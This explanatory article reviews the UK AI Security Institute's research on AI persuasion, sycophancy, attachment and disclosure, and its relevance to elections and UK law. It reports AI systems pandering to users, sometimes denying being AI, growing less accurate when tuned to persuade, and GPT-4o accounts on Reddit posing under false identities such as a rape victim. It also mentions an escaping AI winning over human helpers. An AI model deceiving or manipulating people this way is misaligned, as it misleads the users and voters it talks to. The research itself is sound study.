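# The UK AI Security Institute's persuasion research and the debate over persuasion as a frontier AI risk

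## What does the Human Influence team study, and what is in dispute?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its Human Influence team runs large experiments on how AI systems change what people believe and do. AI developers and researchers disagree about whether persuasion is a severe risk comparable to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (AI systems acting outside human oversight). The team's results are some of the best evidence either side has.

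### The institute and the team

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £360 million of government money, roughly 100 employees and no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models, but the institute gets access to some models before the public does. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their day, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It passes its findings to the developers, who decide what to do about them.

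The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025 lists human influence last among six risk domains. The other five are cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve weapons as well as medicine), criminal misuse, autonomous systems and societal resilience. AISI does not call the list a ranking, so the order is weak evidence that it considers human influence less serious. The agenda's opening examples of the most serious emerging risks are slightly stronger evidence, since they include cyber, chemical and biological risks, crime and autonomous systems, but not human influence. Still, AISI reserves the list for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. A year later, a New York Times reporter put the manipulation of human behaviour among the three most serious risks the institute works on, alongside cyberthreats and chemical and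 biological weapons.

AISI gives two reasons for the work. The first is that as people hand more decisions to AI systems, the systems may become able to manipulate them openly or steer them without their noticing. This would erode individual autonomy and, at scale, could unsettle whole societies. The second is that many other dangers depend on influencing a person. An attacker who wants a password may have to talk an employee into giving it up, and an AI system that escapes control may first have to win over someone who can help it. So far the worry is mostly about the future. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (December 2025) reports little evidence that anyone was using AI systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

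The team's task, as a 2026 job advertisement (the AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant*) puts it, is to study "when, why, and how frontier AI systems influence human attitudes and behaviour". Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, is an author of its papers on persuasion, sycophancy and disclosure alike. Kobi Hackenburg leads the persuasion research, and other regular names are Hannah Rose Kirk, Anna Gausen and Lennart Luettgau. Much of the persuasion work is joint with university researchers, among them Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics and Luke Hewitt of Stanford. The main lines of work are these:

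- On persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots) argue for positions on 707 political issues, to find out what makes a model persuasive.
- On sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear, Magda Dubois and colleagues found in the AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that models pander far more to a user who asserts a claim than to one who asks whether it is true.
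- On attachment to AI, Kirk led a month-long trial in which the researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, and found that people came to want its company more while enjoying it less.
- On whether AI admits to being AI, Gausen, Sarenne Wallbridge and colleagues collected 3,152 questions that people would use to find out, and reported in the AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (2026) that text models faced with a direct question owned up between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model.
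- On political information-seeking, the team has studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and Hackenburg, in an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), summed up the finding as a gain in political knowledge equal to that from internet search.

These are big studies by the standards of psychology. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen put the total at nearly 100,000 participants. About 77,000 took part in the persuasion experiments, 3,500 in the attachment trial, and 16,000 in games in which an AI tried to get secret information out of them. That total excludes two persuasion studies from 2026. One had 7,218 participants, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had about 18,000.

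### Persuasion and manipulation

In everyday speech, "persuasion" covers anything from a good lecture to a con. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, offers the most useful definitions for AI. Its broadest term is influence. Coercion is influence through threats or other incentives too strong to refuse, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

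Persuasion here means any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, honest or not. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Manipulation doesn't require lying. Someone can play on a lonely person's guilt, for example, without giving them any false beliefs.

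(The AISI team cuts things up a little differently. Gausen treats deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking as three separate capabilities that often occur together, so for her deception stands beside persuasion, while for El-Sayed and colleagues it falls inside it.)

Suppose a chatbot is trying to convince a resident that her town should close its high street to cars. It describes a real study of a similar town where injuries fell, and her support rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale. If the chatbot had invented the study, it would have manipulated her, even if her support rose by the same amount. This is close to what the team sees in its data, where accurate and inaccurate claims are associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Although this is a correlation, it is enough to show that the size of an effect doesn't indicate whether the method was honest.

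El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. They add that honest persuasion can also cause harm. For example, someone following good advice may give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. So the means of persuasion and its consequences need separate assessment. The Human Influence team assesses the means partly by counting and checking the factual claims in each conversation, which will catch an invented study but not true statements selected to frighten.

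### How a persuasion experiment works

The team prefers randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, using participants from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Participants first answered three questions about how much they agreed with a statement on British policy, and the average gave a score from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The two sides exchanged text messages for two to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again.

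Random assignment is what lets the researchers talk about causes. Before the conversation the groups differ only by luck, and with thousands of people luck mostly evens out, so a gap that opens up afterwards has to come from the conversations. A simple before-and-after comparison would not do. People change their answers a little just because someone asks them twice, and an hour of news or a second thought can shift them as well. The control group goes through all of this too. The persuasive effect is therefore the gap between the groups at the end:

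$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average agreement after the conversation. The researchers also adjust for each person's starting score and for the issue, which removes much of the noise.

Control participants in the 2025 experiments had no persuasive conversation, while those in the 2026 contest had an "active control", a chat with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral and non-political. The active control is the stricter test because both groups spend time chatting, so any effect of chatting itself cancels out. Politeness could still affect the results, because a person who has just spent a quarter of an hour with a persuader knows which answer the persuader wanted and may give it to be polite. Hackenburg and colleagues' best reply is that a small part of the effect remained when they went back to participants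 five to ten months later, which would be odd if people had only been polite.

The samples have to be large because the differences the team wants to detect are small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 63 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. It needs about 6,300 per group to detect a one-point difference between two AI models. The team also compares dozens of models, prompts and training methods.

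An effect of 10 points means that the persuaded group's average ends 10 points higher than the control group's, for example at 60 instead of 50. That difference could come from everyone moving by 10 points, or from one person in five moving by 50 while the others stayed where they were. It does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 is still opposed, while someone who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides, so conversions have to be counted separately. In the 2026 contest, 48 per cent of the people who started out opposed and talked with an AI changed sides, a much larger number than the average shift in points in the same experiment.

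Nor is a 10-point effect a forecast of votes. It describes a view about one policy, minutes after a conversation that the participant had agreed to have for money. Whether the change lasts and whether anyone acts on it are further questions, and the team has had to measure them separately, by surveying people again months later and by watching what they do with real money. (In its donation experiment each participant could give away part of a £1 bonus, so there a "point" is one penny.)

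Human trials are slow and expensive, and cheaper tests exist. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to manipulate, or have it interact with a simulated user. Gausen objects that such tests examine only the model's side of the exchange, whereas influence also depends on who the user is, how long the contact lasts and where it takes place. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google (2026) take a similar view in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where they call current methods limited and propose studies of people interacting with AI in specific settings. The price of a human trial is a practical problem for a company that has to test every new model before launch.

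### Frontier safety frameworks and the dispute

A company's frontier safety framework determines whether it has to run such tests. In this published policy, the developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, typically help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the kinds of autonomy that could lead to loss of control. For each capability, the developer describes a level that would call for action, tests new models against it, and commits to having safeguards ready before releasing a model that reaches it.

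OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The framework lists Tracked Categories, which are capabilities the company must measure and guard against before release. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

A developer can still do a good deal about a capability that is not on its list. It can forbid customers to run covert propaganda, close the accounts of those who try, and publish research. But it has not promised to test for the capability before launch and hold the model back if the result is bad. Even that promise is limited, since developers write these documents and can rewrite them. AISI cannot add a capability to a developer's list, but it can supply evidence and bring people together. In September 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's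 work*, it held a conference for companies and researchers on designing and implementing the frameworks.

The dispute is about whether persuasion belongs on these lists. OpenAI removed it from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. One view is that persuasion is a social problem that companies and platforms can handle through usage rules and monitoring once a model is in use. The other is that a model that could shift the beliefs of millions of people, or of the few people who oversee it, should be tested for that ability before anyone can use it. The factual disagreement is over how far effects from a paid online experiment carry over to elections and online life, and whether manipulation could ever do harm on the scale of a biological attack. There is also disagreement about what to list, because a company that tracks "harmful manipulation"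 has a narrower job than one that tracks "persuasion".

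## How persuasive is AI in the team's experiments?

In the typical condition of the team's largest study, a conversation with an AI shifted opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In a later contest with human persuaders, the AI side averaged 13.9 points, more than any of the laypeople or debaters it faced, though most of that change had disappeared within ten months. The arguments that shifted opinions most were also not the most effective at getting people to act.

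### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion* between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK. They varied four things: the model's size, its training after basic training, the instructions in its prompt, and the information it has about the person it is talking to. They also used AI tools, validated against professional fact-checkers, to pick out and grade 466,769 factual claims the models made. The gains below are in points, and the last column gives the persuasive effect without the change.

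| What changed | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in basic training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The expected gain from giving a model *k* times the computation is

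$$\text{gain} = 1.59 \times \log_{10} k$$

so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points, at enormous cost. The cleanest evidence for this comes from open models, which anyone can download and alter, because the researchers could give them all the same later training and isolate the effect of size. Among commercial models the slope was only 0.32 and could easily have been zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its version of March 2025, was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both probably much larger.

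Its advantage seems to lie in post-training, the work a developer does after basic training to shape a model's behaviour. The March 2025 version beat the August 2024 version of the same model by 3.5 points, though outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed. According to the formula, gaining as much from size alone would take roughly 160 times the computation.

The researchers also tried two methods of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so far did not measurably improve persuasiveness. A reward model worked better. This was a second AI system that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level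 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained far less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Since people with modest resources could do what the researchers did with Llama, the safety policies of a few large companies may not be enough to contain persuasion.

Changing the prompt is cheaper still. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two favourites of the research literature did worse than the bare instruction. One was moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and swaps personal stories. (A chatbot has no personal stories to swap, so this may be a poor test of deep canvassing.)

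Personalisation mattered least, although it has caused much of the public alarm since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted individual voters in 2016. The researchers told models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions added nine facts such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the study had enough participants to detect a large effect. It does not rule out a large effect from richer data, such as years of someone's private messages.

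AI is also more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by about 3 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who disagreed at the start. They used part of the data to find the most persuasive conditions and the rest to estimate how well these worked, but they did not build and test a single system that combined them.

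### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The models were mostly accurate, with 81 per cent of their claims passing the check. But the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the average condition, the AI made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate.

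The evidence is mostly against the idea that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The AI Security Institute suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Training on past conversations made the open models 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

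### AI against skilled human persuaders

If AI persuades by producing facts quickly, it should be more persuasive than even people who argue for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise on real participants, and £1,000 cash bonuses were on offer. AI beat laypeople by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6.

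The researchers then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, go over their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed by 4.1 points. (The 4.6-point lead is a pooled estimate. Against the AI in their own experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, so the practice may have helped.)

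The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed in some conversations, it lost 4.2 points and finished level with the coached debaters.

The contest therefore shows that AI is better than humans at persuading strangers in typed conversations, where the side that writes more has an advantage. The software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, and canvassers normally speak rather than type. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) limits the claim to "short text conversations", which seems right. Within that limit the result looks solid, because the humans had money, preparation and practice, while the AI had little more than a prompt.

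### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. It also predicted which humans were more persuasive, and after the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. They fitted the relationship on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

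Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to be brief and slow, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell by only 6 or 7. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

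It is plausible but not proven that the AI persuades more when it makes more claims, because nobody randomised the number of claims alone. The slowed-down AI made fewer claims, but it also wrote fewer words and kept people waiting. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, which supports the account. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

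The third possibility is the most troubling, since someone impressed by a long list of claims may not check them. Participants were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if listeners cannot filter out false claims, the accuracy of a persuasive AI depends on the people who build and deploy it. They add that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so AI could leave people better or worse informed than the persuasion it replaces.

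### From opinions to actions

In the last of the four experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve. People who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6p more than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI got more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

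Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference between their effects, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI wins in the laboratory but thinks the paper substantially overstates its donation result. The sums were fractions of a pound, and real decisions about giving may work differently. AppcoUK's record supports the objection. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and giving that much is a different decision from giving up part of a bonus received minutes earlier. The stakes were small for both the AI and the canvassers, so they don't explain why the AI won, but they could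 have hidden the canvassers' skill if it lies in getting people to commit larger sums. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the donation was "low-stakes", and that results may differ for large or recurring donations and for votes.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* covers two experiments with real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could also donate from a bonus, and the AI increased the amount they gave by only about 5 per cent of the bonus. The causes, models and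 prompts differed from those in the Save the Children experiment, so neither experiment's donation figure is a general measure of AI's power to raise money.

More surprisingly, how much the AI changed people's opinions did not predict how much it increased signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but other results from them are consistent with this finding. Providing information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the most effective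 prompt, which let the model mix all the strategies. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also had larger effects on opinion (a correlation of about 0.86), but not on signing (about −0.15).

Claim density may explain how AI changes minds, but it does not seem to explain how AI gets people to act, possibly because the two effects occur in different people. In exploratory analyses, the change in opinion came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Getting a sympathiser to sign is closer to what campaigners call mobilisation, and it may take a nudge more than an argument. Facts about what an action will achieve could still help. The AI in the Save the Children experiment used such facts, but it was tested with only one strategy, so we can't tell whether they were the reason it succeeded.

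These results are evidence against using opinion surveys alone to decide which model or prompt is most dangerous. All eight strategies also produced sizeable effects within 7.5 percentage points of each other, which suggests that the choice of technique may matter less than getting people into the conversation at all.

### How long the influence lasts

In the Levers study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again after five to ten months. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a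 detectable effect on how much they gave.

A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect on opinions and, as far as anyone can tell, none on giving. The researchers did not register the follow-up in advance, so they had more freedom in analysing it than in the main experiments. The follow-up also measured the effect of only one conversation, whereas people who use chatbots tend to use them repeatedly. Gausen says that influence accumulates over repeated contact, while Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

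The team's closest evidence is about attachment rather than political opinion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 people to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked with it once. The researchers controlled the AI's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down. The warmest version joked, professed feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

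Warm models started out 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 by the twentieth session. Yet people with warm models reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also ended the month more interested in future AI companionship, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person would show this pattern. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, not far above the typical 2025 model's. Using a warm model for a month had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

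Some of these effects could make later persuasion easier. Reliance, which Kirk and colleagues measured partly by whether people acted on the AI's advice, was slightly higher with warm models. It was much higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics, and that gap widened over the four weeks. After a month, people with warm models were also 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, though a single conversation made no detectable difference. A model's claims to have feelings are in a sense arguments for that conclusion, so this is the closest the trial comes to a persuasion result. The published outcomes do not include political opinions, so they don't show whether people who miss a chatbot also become easier for it to persuade.

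## What do the findings mean for elections and online safety?

Laboratory experiments measure how an AI affects people who are already talking to it. In an election, much of the difficulty is getting people to start that conversation, which is the main reason to expect smaller effects on elections than on survey answers. That reason is weaker where people already choose to consult a chatbot. UK law places few limits on otherwise lawful persuasion in either case.

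### From the laboratory to a campaign

The experiments closest to a real vote are by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature in 2025. During election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts, and the AI again persuaded people with facts and evidence. So the effect is not confined to policy questions that people have barely thought about. But the participants were already in an experiment, so the results don't measure how hard it is to find an audience.

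Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the hard part is reaching voters. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The AI's side of a conversation costs very little, so most of that money presumably goes on reaching people. The saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly give it a new kind of power, since persuading 100,000 voters would still cost $4.8 million to $7.5 million, compared with $10 million by traditional methods.

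He also argues that shifting a view someone already holds is harder still. The experiments give this claim less support, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of methods had a larger effect on people who disagreed at the start, though these people also had more room to move. Party loyalty may, however, be harder to change than an opinion about a policy.

Linch is sceptical for a different reason. If AI were as good as professional persuaders at the whole job, its use and effects ought to be more visible by now. Despite the laboratory results, Linch's best guess is therefore that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of the median person and that of the median professional.

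This inference is doubtful because the evidence would look much the same if campaigns had not yet adopted the technique, or if nobody had caught the people using it. Some evidence suggests that adoption has been slow. ISD, a research group that studies online manipulation, reports that political campaigns increasingly use AI for research and for generating content, which is very different from using chatbots to argue with voters one at a time.

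Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote in the style of the forum, it ranked around the 78th. The Reddit accounts also used false identities, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

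The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them may not show how much the milder test underestimated AI's ability. Unlike most voters, the forum's members had also invited people to argue with them. Still, the experiment is evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study, and that it may do so with lies that ethics rules keep out of most research.

British election monitoring targets a different risk, deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people). During the May 2026 local elections, the Electoral Commission, which regulates UK elections, used AI to scan about three million social media posts for them. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the software flagged 147 items. Staff found ten of them "really quite misleading" and referred them to the platforms or the police. Vijay Rangarajan,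 the commission's chief executive, said these posts had not had a giant effect.

He was more worried about a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, appeared to withdraw. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that another fake that month showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Such videos work by faking an event, whereas the Human Influence team studies arguments. A scan of public posts would also miss private conversations with chatbots, so the pilot's reassuring result is weak evidence about the kind of AI persuasion the team measures.

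### A worked example

Suppose a campaign got 5 per cent of an electorate to have one conversation each with a persuasive AI. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points five to ten months later, among the people who came back. The average across the whole electorate would move by

$$0.05 \times 12.9 \approx 0.65 \text{ points at once}, \qquad 0.05 \times 1.9 \approx 0.1 \text{ points months later.}$$

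In an electorate of 48 million, about the size of the UK's, that would take 2.4 million conversations of roughly 15 minutes each. The calculation assumes that voters respond as the paid participants did, that they don't pass the argument on, and that the other side has no chatbot.

Neither figure is a share of the vote. People choose a party for many reasons besides a single policy, including habit and dislike of the alternatives. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were also not the ones that got the most people to act.

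Timing and targeting could make the effect matter more. The effect would be near the first figure if the conversation took place the day before the vote, and near the second if it took place the previous winter. A campaign could also concentrate on undecided voters in marginal seats, if it could find them and get them to talk.

The example also suggests why the lack of an observed large effect proves little. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a poll of 1,000 people measures the average to within about 1.2 points either way. A shift of 0.65 points is smaller than that margin, so pollsters could miss the effect of 2.4 million persuasive conversations held by a campaign. But an effect too small for a poll to detect would decide only a close election.

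### When voters ask the questions

Many voters turn to chatbots for political information without being prompted by a campaign. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters, conducted in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent had used one to look up political information relevant to their choice, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. But when respondents were asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9 per cent named chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television, so the 13 per cent figure is probably an upper estimate.

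The team then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people to test how this affects political knowledge. In the first, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

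Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount with either tool. In the statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26. Using a chatbot added a further 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average instead of 20.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed compared with the ordinary chatbot, which is harder to reconcile with the persuasion experiments. People may be harder to persuade when they are asking the questions and want to find something out. But the design could also have hidden an effect, because the model told to argue for a side took opposite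 sides with different people, and the resulting shifts could have cancelled out in the average.

The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for ordinary fact-finding with the chatbots of 2024. But the study covered four issues in one country, in short sessions, and did not include chatbots with web search or chatbots known for a strong political slant.

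Newer evidence is less encouraging. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that Forum AI assessed more than 12,500 answers from four leading chatbots and found a material flaw in about 90 per cent of those on the US midterm elections. A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The article's author works for Forum AI as an expert. The finding is a reason to repeat the British trial with current models. It doesn't contradict the British result, since someone can learn from an answer that contains an error, and search results contain errors too.

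Many more people are now exposed to chatbots' errors. The 2024 survey implies that about 41 per cent of eligible voters used chatbots. By November 2026, two thirds of UK adults used them, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). If 32 per cent of users still consulted them before an election, that would be about one adult in five.

The attention bottleneck mostly constrains outsiders, such as a campaign or a foreign state that has to find its own audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, and its users often trust what the chatbot tells them. In the 2024 survey, 87 per cent of people who had used chatbots for political information thought the information was accurate. A deliberate or accidental slant in such a chatbot would reach voters at no extra cost.

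### What UK law covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the main British law on harmful material online. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that the Act applies to search engines and to services where users share content with each other, such as social media. These services must reduce the risk of illegal activity and remove illegal content, and they have extra duties to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine companies that break it.

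According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a social media service, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that meets none of these conditions and talks to one user at a time. If a user posts AI-written text on social media, the Act treats it like anything else the user posts.

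The government is closing part of this gap. In February 2026 it promised to bring all chatbot providers under the illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, gives ministers the power to do so by regulation. The law firm Wiggin says the power extends to illegal AI-generated content and to the use of AI services to commit or assist the most serious categories of offence. Even if ministers used it fully, most political persuasion would be unaffected, because it is legal to argue for a policy, even with poor arguments.

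Foreign interference is the main exception. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to use deception or coercion on behalf of a foreign power with the aim of manipulating how people take part in British politics. Lying about who is speaking can count as deception, so a foreign state that ran chatbots posing as British voters would probably be committing this offence. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to actively guard against it. The offence doesn't apply to a domestic party, company or billionaire acting independently of any foreign power.

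Election law is also changing, mostly in other respects. The Representation of the People Bill, which the House of Lords was examining in committee in late 2026, would lower the voting age to 16. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records a new clause to stop parties accepting cryptocurrency donations. Kambo's *Loose ends* (2026) reports that the Electoral Commission wants Parliament to strengthen the bill before it passes.

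Several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians, but ministers refused, saying there is no reliable way to tell whether AI made something. Mortimer notes that existing law does little to help victims. The Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexualised fakes, and suing for defamation is expensive when the culprit is anonymous. When Freeman reported the video of himself, the Metropolitan Police told him it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

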